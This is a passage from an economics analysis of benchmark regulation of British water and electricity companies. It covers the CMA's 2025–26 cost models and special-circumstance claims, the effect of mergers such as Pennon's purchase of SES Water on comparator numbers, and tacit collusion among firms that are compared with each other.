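A driver that improves the fit too little gets a coefficient of exactly zero and drops out. A higher λ removes more drivers. The CMA chose λ by leaving out one observation at a time and checking how well a model fitted to the rest predicted it. It then ran an ordinary regression on the remaining drivers, because the penalty makes the LASSO coefficients too small.

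Energy prices and regional construction wages were among the variables considered, and energy prices were kept in both the water and wastewater models. In the CMA's final water model of March 2026, doubling the energy price raises predicted cost by about 8%, and a 10% increase in treatment complexity raises it by about 4%. With energy prices included, the average company's score stayed close to 1 after 2021. The upper-quartile score became 0.93 for water and 0.94 for wastewater, which raised the required catch-up saving from about 1% to 7% and 6% respectively.

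The CMA was right to include energy in the comparison. But its energy price index is national, with one value per year, so the estimated effect of energy prices rests on 13 values. Any other cost that rose across the industry at the same time, such as chemicals or repairs to ageing pipes, could show up as an effect of energy prices. If energy then became cheaper and those other costs did not, the model would set cost allowances too low. The CMA considered basing later corrections for energy prices on energy's share of costs instead of the estimated coefficient, which would limit the problem.

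Merging drivers also made the equation hard to interpret. The coefficient on size in the water model is negative (–0.683) because of the weights in the merged measure, not because larger companies cost less to run. Converted back to separate drivers, the coefficients on properties and mains are both positive and add up to slightly more than 1. In a cost equation, this means that costs rise slightly faster than size, although the CMA took it as a sign of some economies of scale in its working paper.

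Thames Water, which was not one of the five, called the merging opaque and unstable. It also objected that LASSO does not give companies a stable benchmark over time. United Utilities (2025) had made a similar complaint about the CMA's earlier version, arguing that unpredictable cost drivers make it harder to plan maintenance. Portsmouth Water thought principal components worsened its concerns about automated modelling. The CMA answered that interpretation is a useful check, but that a benchmark's main purpose is to predict costs accurately and identify relative efficiency.

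An automatic rule has the advantage that neither the regulator nor a company can easily steer it towards a preferred model, although somebody still has to write the list of candidates. Cliffe (2025), an individual who responded to the CMA, thought the CMA's list far too restricted, given that Ofwat's data contain hundreds of variables. But firms also need to be able to predict the rule, and the CMA's method is weaker in this respect, particularly because it replaced an approach that the companies had spent years discussing with Ofwat. Oxera adds that the CMA itself had pushed Ofwat towards more interpretable models in a 2015 case about Bristol Water.

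### What the 5,000 runs tested

The CMA used a bootstrap to check how stable its results were. It drew 5,000 new datasets at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran the analysis on each. For the five companies' water allowances, the middle half of the results lay within 5% of the median, and the CMA's own figures were near the centre. Each driver in the water model was retained in at least 92% of the runs.

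The choice of cost drivers was less clear for wastewater. The CMA's model includes the share of sewage treated at very small works, which stayed in 57% of the runs, but omits regional wages, which stayed in 59%. The CMA argued that omitting wages hardly affects predictions, because correlated drivers carry much the same information. That is reasonable for a company with a typical combination of circumstances, but less so for one with, say, high wages and few small works.

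These runs are a weak test of how far the results depend on any one company. If the CMA drew single company-years, as its description suggests, nearly all of the 5,000 datasets included some data from every company. Some respondents had instead tried removing a whole company. The CMA rejected that test as selective and said that the rules on water mergers might prevent such a loss of data. But those rules don't affect whether an unusual company already has too much influence on the other companies' scores.

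The measures of fit also need careful interpretation. The water model accounts for 97% of the variation in costs, but much of that variation arises because large companies spend more than small ones. Its typical prediction error was 11% smaller than that of Ofwat's models, and the wastewater model's was 9% smaller. The CMA measured these errors on the data it had used to build the models, and acknowledged that any model should do well on such a test. It also used a 0.4% difference in fit to choose between one equation for all water costs and separate equations for treatment and distribution.

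### How far the allowances moved

The CMA published provisional models in October 2025, revised them in December and adopted final ones in March 2026. The table compares the resulting allowances for modelled base costs in 2025–30, after the catch-up saving, in £ million at 2022/23 prices. The October and December figures add together the water and wastewater allowances in the CMA's working paper, and the others come from Oxera.

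| Company | Ofwat | CMA, October | CMA, December | CMA, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglian | 3,807 | 3,655 | 3,604 | 3,601 |
| Northumbrian | 2,351 | 2,231 | 2,156 | 2,154 |
| South East | 840 | 867 | 825 | 824 |
| Southern | 2,778 | 2,814 | 2,725 | 2,722 |
| Wessex | 1,504 | 1,520 | 1,427 | 1,426 |
| All five | 11,280 | 11,087 | 10,737 | 10,728 |
| Whole industry | 41,542 | 39,529 | 38,579 | 38,547 |

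Under the December models, the industry's modelled allowance was 7.1% lower than the one Ofwat had set. In March the difference was 7.2% for the industry and 4.9%, or £552 million, for the five companies. The industry figures are hypothetical, because the CMA's decision applied only to the five. Had it applied to every company, Thames Water would have lost 14.3% of its modelled allowance and Hafren Dyfrdwy, a small company in Wales, would have gained 9.4%.

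Most of the industry-wide cut came from the tougher benchmark. Before the catch-up saving, the December models predicted costs only 1.5% lower than Ofwat's models did for the industry, and 1.0% higher for the five companies. The new drivers had more effect on how the money was divided between companies than on the total. For water alone, also before the catch-up saving, predicted costs were 8.7% higher than in Ofwat's models for Southern and 2.0% lower for Northumbrian.

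Wessex's water allowance fell 16.5%, from £634 million in October to £529 million in December. The CMA used the same data both times but changed how it merged and selected drivers, partly because the order in which they appeared in the computer code could affect the October results.

Northumbrian Water (2026) objected that efficiency scores reflect more than efficiency, and that companies' experience since 2020 showed the previous benchmark had been too demanding. It had earlier called the CMA's models over-fitted, meaning that they matched quirks of past data that would not recur. Ofwat replied that relaxing the benchmark while claiming that the models had become more robust would be inconsistent. Ofwat's argument is sound if the models fit more closely because they capture real differences between companies. If they fit more closely because they are over-fitted, the gaps between scores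 would be artificially small, which would tend to make the upper-quartile benchmark too lenient. Over-fitting is therefore a better reason to doubt an individual company's predicted cost than to call the benchmark too strict.

The five companies' total base allowance fell by only £32 million, according to the CMA. The CMA had offset most of the cut from the models by granting more for replacing assets and for companies' special circumstances, and by expecting productivity to grow 0.7% a year instead of 1%. An authority can change its models drastically and still arrive at nearly the same total, so the total is a poor guide to whether the models were right.

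### Claims for special circumstances

A regression with few observations can include only a few cost drivers, so companies may ask for extra money for circumstances it misses. Ofwat's *Econometric base cost models for PR24* (2023) describes these requests, called cost adjustment claims, as a complement to the models that covers specific circumstances that materially affect costs. Companies made 64 claims in the 2024 review, and Ofwat accepted 28 of them at least in part.

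South East Water claimed that its water treatment works were too small to benefit from economies of scale, and Ofwat allowed it £14 million. In October 2025 the CMA provisionally decided that no separate payment was necessary, because its treatment model already included the average size of works. The model appeared to show that larger works reduced costs. The CMA then corrected the coefficient on size from –0.083 to +0.083 on its case page, *Water PR24 price redeterminations* (2025). Larger works were therefore associated with higher costs in the model, so including size had lowered the predicted costs of companies with small works.

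For its final decision, the CMA ran a second regression to test whether the size of treatment works explained any of the differences its cost model had left unexplained. It estimated that small works would cost South East an extra £17.0 million over five years, Southern £13.5 million and Wessex £28.0 million. Anglian and Northumbrian had larger works, and the model overstated their costs by £18.0 million and £27.5 million. The CMA paid the first three companies in full but took nothing from the other two. It therefore added £58.5 million to the five companies' allowances, although the net total of its estimates was £13.0 million. Across the industry, paying only the positive adjustments would cost £285.9 million, compared with £92.1 million if the negative ones were also applied.

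In Shleifer's scheme, correcting for a visible difference raises some firms' payments and lowers others'. In the example of firms A and B, the regulator added £100 to A's payment for its corrosive soil and subtracted £100 from B's. If the regulator makes only the addition, both firms receive £1,000, and customers pay £2,000 for a service that costs £1,900.

Companies have an incentive to raise only the differences that put them at a disadvantage, so if the regulator makes no deductions for advantages, successful claims push the industry's allowance above the benchmark. A company with an uncorrected advantage also looks more efficient than it is. If its score helps to set the upper quartile, the other companies have to match an efficiency level that partly reflects the size of that company's treatment works.

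A regulator still has reasons not to cut the allowances of companies with an advantage. Northumbrian's larger works may result from sensible past investment as well as geography, and taking away the benefit would discourage such investment. A mistaken deduction could also leave a company short of money for essential maintenance. A regulator persuaded by these arguments could instead lower every company's allowance slightly to pay for the successful claims, which would at least leave the total unchanged.

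The estimate for small works was not robust. The CMA found no statistically significant effect when it used a simple average of works' sizes instead of a weighted one. It also found none in the unexplained differences from its main water model, which set the companies' allowances. That may be because an effect on treatment costs is harder to detect in a total that includes distribution. Even so, the CMA used an estimate from one model to compensate companies for a gap in another.

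### Sewage by the sea

Southern's second claim was that treating sewage costs more on the coast. Ofwat's *Expenditure allowances cost adjustment claims* rejected it on the grounds that Southern's statistical approach was not robust and a comparison of unit costs was inconclusive. The CMA also provisionally rejected the claim, but accepted it in March 2026.

It used the same two-step method as for small works, this time with the share of sewage treated at coastal works as the driver. The estimated percentage correction to a company's treatment costs is roughly

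–6.3 + 0.226 × the percentage of its sewage treated on the coast

The model therefore overpredicts costs by about 6% for a company with no coastal sewage, and the correction becomes positive when about 28% of a company's sewage is coastal. The CMA estimated extra costs of £56.8 million for Southern, £14.8 million for Wessex and £13.2 million for Northumbrian. The model overstated Anglian's costs by £37.2 million.

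The size of the effect depends heavily on the order of the steps. The CMA reported that the other drivers accounted for 65% of the variation in coastal sewage. Its method attributes to those drivers any effect on costs that they share with coastal sewage, and leaves only the remainder for the second step. If the CMA had included coastal sewage in the first regression, the coefficient on coastal sewage would have been 0.226 ÷ (1 – 0.65), or about 0.65, nearly three times as large. The other coefficients would have changed too, so Southern's payment would not have tripled. Both methods are defensible, but they imply different costs for being on the coast. The data are also flawed, because Northumbrian changed how it measured the sewage at three coastal works in 2021/22.

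### Telling robust scores from fragile ones

A regulator can start by comparing a company's results across several reasonable models. In all three of the CMA's versions, Northumbrian got 5% to 8% less than Ofwat had allowed. South East, Southern and Wessex gained in October but lost in December. The evidence that Ofwat's models had favoured Northumbrian is therefore stronger than the evidence about the other three. It is still weaker than three independent findings would be, because the CMA's versions use the same data and many of the same cost drivers.

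Agreement on which companies are more efficient does not determine how much each should receive. The overall level of the allowances depended mostly on whether the models included energy prices, which all 24 of Ofwat's water models left out. Looking for assumptions that all the models share is at least as useful as adding another model variant.

Removing each company in turn would show whether any one comparator strongly affects the others' scores. Because this test treats all companies alike, it would meet the CMA's objection that such tests are selective. The regulator can also test the models' predictions against a year of data not used to build them. Accounts for 2024/25 were available before the CMA's final decision, and Oxera notes that the CMA used them to update performance targets but not the base cost models. Testing the models against those accounts could have shown whether the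 closer fit to past costs also meant better predictions.

Statistical tests cannot establish that a persistent gap between a company's actual and predicted costs is waste. An inefficient company and one with an unmeasured handicap can both spend 10% more than predicted every year, and more years of data will only make the estimate of that gap more precise. Someone has to inspect the company's pipes and contracts to find the cause. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the industry for the government in 2025, recommended relying less on mechanical cost comparisons and giving more weight to each company's circumstances.

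A regulator can still use a fragile score to decide where to investigate, but should give it less weight when setting prices. Wessex's combined water and wastewater allowance fell by 6% between October and December 2025 only because the CMA revised its models. That reduction was about as large as the entire catch-up saving the CMA asked for.

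## How many comparators are enough

Each firm's actual cost will differ from its predicted cost, however carefully the regulator adjusts for circumstances. Suppose these unexplained differences have a standard deviation of 10%, so that about two-thirds of firms spend within 10% of the prediction. The average of n comparators then has a standard error of 10% ÷ √n, which is how far it typically falls from the average of an unlimited number of similar firms. The standard error is 2.5% with 16 comparators, 4.5% with five and 5.8% with three.

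But the regulator uses the average to judge a further firm, which has an unexplained difference of its own. The gap between that firm and the average has a standard deviation of

10% × √(1 + 1/n)

which is 10.3% with 16 comparators, 11.0% with five and 11.5% with three. Most of the error comes from the peculiarities of the firm under examination, and no number of comparators will remove them. On this calculation, a regulator loses surprisingly little by going from 16 comparators to three.

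Having few comparators hurts the regulator more when it has to decide whether a gap is unusual, because it must estimate the normal spread of costs from the same few firms. The last column of the table shows how large a gap would have to be for a conventional statistical test at the 5% level to distinguish the firm from its comparators, if the comparators' costs had a sample standard deviation of exactly 10%.

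| Comparators | Standard error of their average | Standard deviation of the gap | Gap needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5% | 10.3% | 22% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 11.5% | 50% |

A firm that spends 35% more than average stands out clearly among 16 comparators, but the regulator could not rule out ordinary variation with only three. These figures are based on the assumption that the firms are independent and their costs follow a normal distribution.

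### Each cost driver uses up comparators

Water companies differ too much for their costs to be compared with a simple average. Ofwat noted in its opinion on Pennon's purchase of Bristol Water that its cost models have always adjusted for size, density, terrain and treatment complexity. Ofwat has to estimate the effect of each factor from the same small group of firms.

If k is the number of cost drivers, and the drivers also follow a normal distribution, the typical error in predicting the cost of a firm outside the sample is

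10% × √[(1 + 1/n) × (n − 2) ÷ (n − k − 2)]

| Comparators | No cost drivers | One driver | Four drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.3% | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 11.2% | 14.8% |
| 7 | 10.7% | 12.0% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 11.0% | 13.4% | no limit |

A cost model with four drivers fits five comparators perfectly, but its predictions for another firm can be far off. The regulator could drop three of the drivers, but the effects of density or hills would then become part of the unexplained cost differences, whose standard deviation would no longer be 10%.

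Andrew Smith, a professor at the University of Leeds who advised Ofwat on the Bristol merger, thought this problem had received too little attention in earlier merger cases, which concentrated on how a merger would change the industry's total allowance. He argued that a regulator first needs a credible equation, and that it is hard to tell inefficiency from the effects of scale or density when a firm has few peers of similar size or density.

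As with Ofwat's 200 observations, extra years of data add less information than the same number of independent observations would. Suppose 80% of the variance in unexplained differences comes from factors that don't change from year to year. Five firms observed for 13 years provide 65 observations. If these were independent, the standard error of the average would be 1.2%. Because of the unchanging factors, it would be 4.0%, compared with 4.5% from a single year, so the 65 observations give about the same precision as six firms observed once.

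### The best of a smaller group

A regulator that uses the best firm as its benchmark has a further problem, because the best of 17 firms is likely to have lower costs than the best of three, even if the two groups have the same average cost. The table shows how far below average cost each benchmark is expected to be, again assuming a standard deviation of 10%.

| Firms | Best firm | Upper quartile |
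|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.9% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 4.2% |

The best firm is 1.79 standard deviations from the average with 17 firms, 1.16 with five and 0.85 with three. Shrinking the group from 17 to three therefore makes a best-firm benchmark less than half as demanding and weakens an upper-quartile benchmark by about a third.

Comparing fewer firms produces a less demanding efficiency target, but part of that difference comes from luck and data errors. If these account for half the variance in costs, the best firm in the larger group appears 17.9% cheaper than average but is expected to be only 9.0% more efficient. With three firms, the figures are 8.5% and 4.2%. The best firm in a larger group therefore tends to be more efficient, but its costs also overstate its efficiency by more percentage points.

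SES Water, a company south of London, had an exceptional result of this kind. Its supply interruptions averaged 72 seconds per property in 2019/20, according to Ofwat. The next best company averaged 201 seconds, and SES's own average over the previous four years was 444 seconds. A regulator that set 72 seconds as the standard would have required every company to match a level that SES itself had not come close to in those years.

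### Pennon buys SES Water

British law restricts mergers between water companies because they reduce the number of comparators. If two water companies with turnovers above £10 million merge, the CMA must open an in-depth "phase 2" investigation unless the merger is unlikely to harm (in legal terms, "prejudice") Ofwat's ability to make comparisons, or the benefits to customers outweigh the harm. The CMA can accept binding promises from the companies instead of opening an investigation.

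In January 2024 Pennon, which already owned South West Water and Bristol Water, bought SES. The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024) describes three ways to measure how much precision Ofwat's cost models would lose from the merger.

The "general" approach uses only the number of firms, so it gives the same answer whichever company disappears. For a simple average, going from 17 comparators to 16 increases the standard error by 3.1%. For the cost models, Ofwat and Pennon's adviser, Oxera, agreed on a figure that the CMA published only as a range of 0–5%.

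The "specific" approach combines the two companies' data and re-estimates the models. Oxera found that this narrowed the confidence intervals around predicted costs by 5–10% on average. Ofwat objected that an industry average hides the effects on individual companies. It tested 24 models on 15 companies, and precision worsened in 204 of the 360 combinations. One company's predictions became less precise in 20 of the 24 models, while two other companies' did so in only eight.

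The "qualitative" approach is to check whether the merger removes useful variation in the cost drivers. For instance, if only SES has an unusual combination of circumstances, its disappearance makes their effect on cost harder to estimate. Oxera found that merging the two companies' data increased the variation between companies for nine of the 15 drivers it examined.

A model can become more precise when a merger removes a company. Suppose five firms have annual costs of £94, £97, £100, £103 and £121 per property. Their average has a standard error of £4.74. The £97 firm then buys the £121 firm, which is a fifth of its size, and the two report a combined cost of £101. The figures are now £94, £100, £101 and £103, and the standard error falls to £1.94.

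The regulator has learned nothing from this. The expensive firm still costs £121 per property to run, but its costs no longer appear separately, so nobody will ask whether waste or a missing cost driver explains them. Ofwat reported that SES had been highly inefficient and lay well above the regression lines, so removing it reduced the scatter in much the same way. SES also had the lowest value for one measure of pumping, and many of the models that seemed to improve used that measure.

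The CMA gave most weight to the general approach, because the specific approach is hard to interpret and can make a model look more robust than it is. That is reasonable in a short first-phase inquiry. But the general approach always finds some loss, so it cannot identify a harmless merger. The specific approach is better evidence of who would suffer if its results are read company by company. But Ofwat's 2024 models were only a rough guide to those it would use in 2029, when the merger would first affect price controls.

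SES was also a leader in several areas of service, so the merger that removed an expensive company from the cost comparison also removed a strong one from the service comparison. For some investment programmes, Ofwat compares only the companies that carry them out, so it starts with fewer than 17.

### A benchmark that tightens by formula

Pennon argued that the merger would help customers because it would make the efficiency benchmark more demanding. Oxera tested this under various assumptions and found a benefit in 80–90% of scenarios.

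Ofwat attributed these benefits to a "formula effect". With 17 firms, the upper quartile is the fifth most efficient firm. With 16, it lies between the fourth and the fifth, and the usual formula gives the fourth firm a quarter of the weight. Suppose the fourth firm spends 92% of its predicted cost and the fifth spends 96%. The benchmark then falls from 96% to 95%, and a company with a predicted cost of £100 million loses £1 million of its allowance, although no firm has become more efficient.

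In Oxera's analysis, South West Water ranked third before the merger, and the merged company ranked third with a slightly worse score. The fourth and fifth firms had not changed. If Ofwat had used the fourth firm as the benchmark, as it did for water in its 2019 price review, the merger would not have changed the benchmark. If it had used the third, the merger would have made the benchmark easier to meet.

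Ofwat was right that the merger produced no new evidence of what an efficient firm could achieve. The formula effect does not consistently favour mergers, either. If each of the 17 firms were equally likely to disappear, the upper quartile would on average stay about 6.2% below average cost. It would tighten to 6.7% if the lost firm ranked below the benchmark and slacken to 4.9% if it ranked above. Pennon's merger tightened the benchmark because it removed the small, inefficient company from the ranking.

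A regulator can avoid the formula effect by always using the firm with the fourth-lowest costs as the benchmark, but that benchmark becomes easier to match as the number of firms falls. The fourth of 17 firms is expected to have costs 8.1% below the average, while the fourth of eight is expected to be only 1.5% below.

According to Ofwat, the benchmark firms in its 2019 review implied a catch-up saving of about £1.2 billion across water and wastewater. Choosing the next firm down the ranking in each service would have reduced that saving to about £450 million. With so few firms, a merger that changes which firm holds a single rank could have a large effect on customers throughout the industry.

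Pennon's earlier purchase of Bristol Water shows how much a merger's estimated effect on customers depends on the model. South West Water ranked fourth in the models used in that case, so combining it with the less efficient Bristol weakened the fourth-placed score, and Oxera's static analysis then found harm to customers. In another set of models South West Water ranked third, and this difference in rank helped turn an apparent harm into an apparent benefit.

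Ofwat conceded that SES was too small to reduce South West Water's efficiency much, and that material harm to the cost benchmark was unlikely. Its main concern was precision. In April 2024 Pennon accepted that there was enough evidence to justify an in-depth phase 2 investigation and asked to move straight to a settlement, so the CMA never examined its finding of a "realistic prospect" of prejudice more closely.

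### Separate accounts under one owner

The CMA accepted Pennon's promises in June 2024 and closed the case. Pennon must report SES's costs, cost drivers and performance separately from those of its other water businesses, which lets Ofwat keep a separate wholesale price control for SES. Pennon also promised to share half the forecast savings from the merger with customers. If the CMA or Ofwat has serious concerns about compliance, either can appoint an outside auditor.

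Pennon had settled the Bristol case similarly. Sharecast's *CMA clears Pennon’s £425m Bristol Water acquisition* reported that Pennon would keep separate price controls for the Bristol region.

If companies report separately after a merger, the regulator keeps data on each of them but still loses an independent comparator. The owner has some freedom in how it divides shared costs, such as those of a head office or computer system, between its companies. If it introduces the same methods in all of them, it also repeats any mistakes. An auditor can check how the costs are allocated, but the companies still lack separate management teams with their own ideas.

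Electricity distribution had already gone further in this direction. Great Britain has 14 regional networks, which belonged to six groups until October 2024, when the Spanish company Iberdrola bought Electricity North West. Iberdrola already owned two networks, so the purchase gave it three and reduced the number of groups to five. The merger was the first to go through a special regime for energy networks that Parliament created in 2023.

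In *Completed Acquisition by Iberdrola, S.A., through its Subsidiary Scottish Power Energy Networks* (2025), the CMA cleared the merger without requiring any commitments from the companies. Ofgem collects data separately for each network on 95% of the costs it assesses, and would continue to do so after the merger. It collects data at group level only for business support costs, which make up the other 5%. Ofgem also thought that combining two of the smallest groups might make the groups easier to compare. The legal test was easier to pass than the one for water mergers, because a merger fails it only if the prejudice is *substantial*.

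Even with the data kept separate, the networks might not have tried as hard to cut their costs. When one network becomes more efficient, it can lower the benchmark and therefore the other networks' future allowances. A common owner bears those losses on its other networks, whereas an independent company can ignore them.

To measure this, the CMA calculated what it called a pseudo-diversion ratio:

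fall in another network's allowance ÷ saving at the network that became more efficient

Suppose a network saves £100, and this saving later lowers its own allowance by £20 and those of two other networks by £15 each. An independent owner of the first network would keep £80, whereas a group that owned all three would keep £50. If the saving required a project that cost £60, the independent owner would gain £20 and the group would lose £10.

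The CMA simulated savings of up to 10% at each of Iberdrola's three networks, using the most recent price control. Electricity North West had set the benchmark, so even modest savings there materially reduced the allowances of all three. The CMA concluded that this result, taken alone, indicated that Electricity North West would have weaker incentives to save money after the merger. The size of the effect is confidential.

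The CMA cleared the merger anyway, largely because Iberdrola could not know which network would set the next benchmark. Eleven networks belonged to other groups, the networks' efficiency scores had moved closer together, and Ofgem might choose a different benchmark. Ofgem did not find it credible that a group would hold back savings at one network to influence targets for the others.

This uncertainty weakens the incentive to hold back. If Electricity North West had a one-in-four chance of setting the next benchmark, the expected loss to its sister networks would be roughly a quarter of what the simulation showed. But some expected loss would remain, and it could lead a group to reject a few projects whose returns look slightly too low, even without a deliberate plan to inflate costs. The CMA also acknowledged that the uncertainty would shrink if fewer groups owned the 14 networks.

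The reasoning fits poorly with the theory of yardstick competition, in which firms should be able to predict the rule. Ofgem's freedom to change the benchmark was a reason to believe that the owner would not exploit the benchmark. A regulator can safely announce its formula when there are many independent owners, but when there are few it may have to choose between a predictable rule and one that is hard to manipulate.

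### Why firms might want to merge

Under a version of Shleifer's rule, a merger can be profitable even if it makes the firms less efficient. Take three identical firms that each sell 100 units at a unit cost of £10. To cut the unit cost by £x, a firm's managers must put in effort worth £25x², which does not appear in the accounts. The regulator sets each firm's price at the average unit cost of the other two and allows it a lump sum of £100 for effort. While the firms are independent, each cuts its unit cost to £8 and breaks even.

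If A and B merge but still report separately, every £1 that A takes off its unit cost lowers B's price by 50p, so the owner does best to cut each firm's unit cost by only £1. A and B then have unit costs of £9, receive £8.50 a unit plus the £100, and make £25 each. C still cuts its unit cost to £8, but it now receives £9 a unit and makes £100. Customers pay £2,900 in total, up from £2,700.

The firm that stayed out gains twice as much as the two merging firms together. Each firm would therefore rather see its rivals merge, which limits the appeal of merging only to soften the benchmark. The effect also shrinks quickly as the industry grows. When two firms have the same owner, the owner keeps £50 of every £100 saved if the industry has three firms, £75 if it has five and £93.75 if it has 17. Spending that did appear in the accounts would distort less, because under Shleifer's full rule it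 would also raise the transfer to the sister firm. A common owner can soften the benchmark without the tacit collusion that separate firms would need.

A yardstick also creates a better reason to merge. Suppose an inefficient company spends £110 million a year and the regulator, based on other firms' costs, allows it £100 million. A buyer that could run it for £98 million would turn a £10 million loss into a £2 million profit. The company's customers might gain later, from better service or a lower benchmark. Blocking such takeovers to preserve a comparator would protect the regulator's data but give up improvements that benchmarking is meant to encourage.

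The legal test weighs the harm that weaker comparison can do to customers everywhere against benefits to the merging companies' customers alone. This asymmetry makes some sense because the wider harm can be large. If the benchmark became 0.1% less demanding, the water industry's modelled allowance for 2025–30 would rise by about £42 million. In the SES case, the CMA found that several of the benefits Pennon listed, such as stronger finances, could have come about without the merger, and that others lacked compelling evidence.

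### Ofwat's criteria since 2025

Ofwat must publish the criteria it uses to assess mergers and say how much weight each one carries. Oxera's *Water mergers* describes the version Ofwat adopted in April 2025, which cut the criteria from seven to four. The old list had separate criteria for the loss of a company with important similarities to others and the loss of one with important differences, so almost any company could qualify under one or the other.

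One of the four new criteria, and the one treated in most detail, is the effect on Ofwat's ability to set efficient cost allowances. Another is the effect on its ability to set appropriate service levels. Ofwat does not give any criterion more weight in advance. It will consider the size and certainty of each effect, then judge whether together they amount to prejudice. This suits an industry in which one company can matter mainly for its costs and another for its service, but it gives a prospective buyer little idea of how Ofwat will weigh costs against service.

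Ofwat also agreed to consider an extra scenario that includes proven customer benefits, such as cost savings from the merger. Previously it had assumed that a merged company's costs would be the sum of the two companies' costs. If a merger creates a lower-cost company, that company could become a more demanding benchmark for other companies. Oxera, which has advised companies in most water mergers since 2002, had recommended the change, and several water companies had asked for more attention to benefits. But Ofwat has to judge the savings before the companies have made them.

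### Is there a defensible minimum?

Pennon suggested during the Bristol case that Ofwat might be able to regulate with as few as six comparators. Oxera supported the argument by re-estimating the existing models with companies removed, and precision appeared to rise substantially as it removed more. Ofwat attributed this to over-fitting. Removing companies also does not simulate mergers well, because mergers leave fewer but larger firms.

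Pennon pointed out that Ofgem manages with fewer companies. Ofwat replied that energy networks are more alike, and that competition already limits more of the energy industry's costs. It denied that any particular number could be sufficient, since two mergers that leave the same number of companies can do very different amounts of damage.

A regulator can nevertheless work out a minimum for a particular task. Suppose it accepts a typical prediction error of at most 12.5%, and the unexplained differences between firms have a standard deviation of 10%. It then needs two comparators by the formula given earlier if no adjustment is necessary, six with one cost driver, and three more for each additional driver. Pennon's figure of six would be defensible if a single driver explained water companies' costs. Ofwat's four drivers require 15 comparators, one fewer than the 16 that each company had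 before the SES merger.

These minimums depend on the error the regulator will tolerate. If it accepts an error of 15% instead of 12.5%, ten comparators are enough for four drivers. The minimums also depend on what the regulator wants the comparison to do. Under Shleifer's rule, one independent comparator is enough to give a firm a strong incentive to cut its costs, even if the resulting price is unfair. The regulator needs far more comparators to establish how much of a firm's cost is waste.

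The best argument for setting a minimum is that merger cases come one at a time, so each loss of a comparator can look tolerable when the CMA considers it alone, even though it makes the next loss more serious. Ofwat estimated that each merger it had assessed reduced precision by the equivalent of 1% to 2% of the industry's cost allowance, but that going from 20 comparators to 15 could have reduced it by up to 10%. It noted that 1% of the costs it assesses this way is about £400 million. This is a measure of possible error, which can favour customers or companies, so customers would not necessarily pay that amount. For a simple average, going from 17 comparators to 16 increases the standard error by 3%, from six to five by 10%, and from three to two by 22%.

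Lost comparators are also hard to replace. In 2016 Ofwat urged caution, arguing that a merger would probably remove an independent comparator permanently. A published minimum could prevent a gradual loss of comparators, provided the regulator did not treat every merger above it as harmless. The regulator would have to count independent owners as well as sets of accounts, and state how many cost drivers the comparison needs. With fewer than about six independent firms, a regulator can estimate the effect of at most one difference in the firms' circumstances, and will need other evidence to account for the rest.

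## Collusion and manipulation among compared firms

Firms that a regulator judges against each other all gain if none of them cuts its costs. Firms A and B again each sell 100 units at a unit cost of £10. As in the merger example, cutting unit cost by £x takes managerial effort worth £25x² that does not appear in the accounts. The regulator sets each firm's price at the other's unit cost and adds a lump sum of £100 for effort. If both firms cut their unit costs by £2, they break even after counting effort, and customers pay £1,800 in total. If neither firm cuts its costs, each receives £10 a unit, which covers its costs, and keeps the £100 lump sum as profit, so customers pay £2,200 in total.

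The firms could gain even more by cutting their costs and reporting them as unchanged. Each would then collect £10 for every unit that cost £8 to produce.

They can do this through tacit collusion, without ever discussing it. Each firm can read the other's costs in the regulator's publications, and both know they will face the same comparison at the next price control. If A holds back and sees that B has too, both may continue.

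Each firm is still tempted to undercut the other. If A cuts its unit cost by £2 and B makes no cut, A gains £200 instead of £100, and B loses £100.

### When collusion lasts

A firm that undercuts gains once, but it may lose the benefits of collusion from then on. Let V_C be a firm's profit in each period when all firms collude, V_D its profit in a period when it alone undercuts, and V_N its profit when all compete. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of £1 received next period. If any undercutting makes the firms compete forever afterwards, collusion lasts when

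δ ÷ (1 − δ) × (V_C − V_N) ≥ V_D − V_C

The left side is the present value of continued collusion after this period, and the right side is the immediate gain from undercutting. In the example, V_C is £100, V_D is £200 and V_N is zero, so collusion lasts if δ is at least 0.5.

If each period is a five-year price control, a firm that discounts the future at 5% a year values £1 in the next price control at 78p today, well above the 50p needed to sustain collusion. Undercutting would be profitable only if the firm discounted at more than about 15% a year. Utilities have steady incomes and long-lived assets, so most are probably patient enough to collude.

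That does not mean they will. Competing in every period is also stable, because no firm gains by holding back alone.

### More firms, and other formulas

In an ordinary market, a firm that breaks a collusive agreement can take its rivals' customers, so cheating becomes more tempting as the number of rivals grows. Regional monopolies cannot take each other's customers. If A's price equals the average unit cost of the other firms, A gains the same extra £100 by cutting its costs below theirs whether it has one comparator or 16, and collusion still requires a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5.

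With 16 comparators, though, A's £2 cut lowers each of the other firms' prices by only 12.5p. Those firms may not notice, or may not think it worth retaliating, and a firm that expects no retaliation has no reason to avoid the cut. The condition above doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every firm sees and punishes every departure.

The benchmark formula also affects how easily firms can sustain collusion. If the average includes the firm's own cost, undercutting is less profitable because it lowers the firm's own price. But firms also lose less when collusion collapses, because firms competing under this formula keep their costs fairly high anyway. In a two-firm example in *Collusion under yardstick competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2004), the second effect was larger. Collusion could last at discount rates of up to 114% per period under the average, and up to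 178% when each firm's price equalled the other's cost. With more firms, each firm's own cost counts for less in the average, and the limit rises from 114% towards 178%.

When the benchmark is the lowest cost among the firms, no firm has an incentive to undercut the others, because reducing its cost below theirs lowers its own price by the same amount.

### Students as monopolists

Potters and colleagues tested the two formulas from their example on undergraduates at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The students played in pairs for 50 rounds. Each ran a monopoly and chose a unit cost between 0 and 25, then a price no higher than the benchmark allowed. Students earned money from the monopoly's profit and from a "management benefit", which represented the comfort of not having to economise. This benefit was largest at a cost of 20, and a pair earned the most in total if both students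 chose 20.

| | Price capped at the other firm's cost | Price capped at the average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 16 | 13 |
| Predicted cost if they compete | 4 | 13.1 |
| Average cost late in the game | 18.4 (round 40) | 16.8 (round 47) |
| Average number of fully collusive rounds | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| Welfare, as a share of the maximum | 76% | 88% |

Welfare here means the combined benefit to customers and firms. Prices followed costs closely, since students charged the maximum allowed in about 99% of cases. The formula that should have produced the ideal outcome did worse than the average. It reached 76%, barely above the 73% that full collusion would give.

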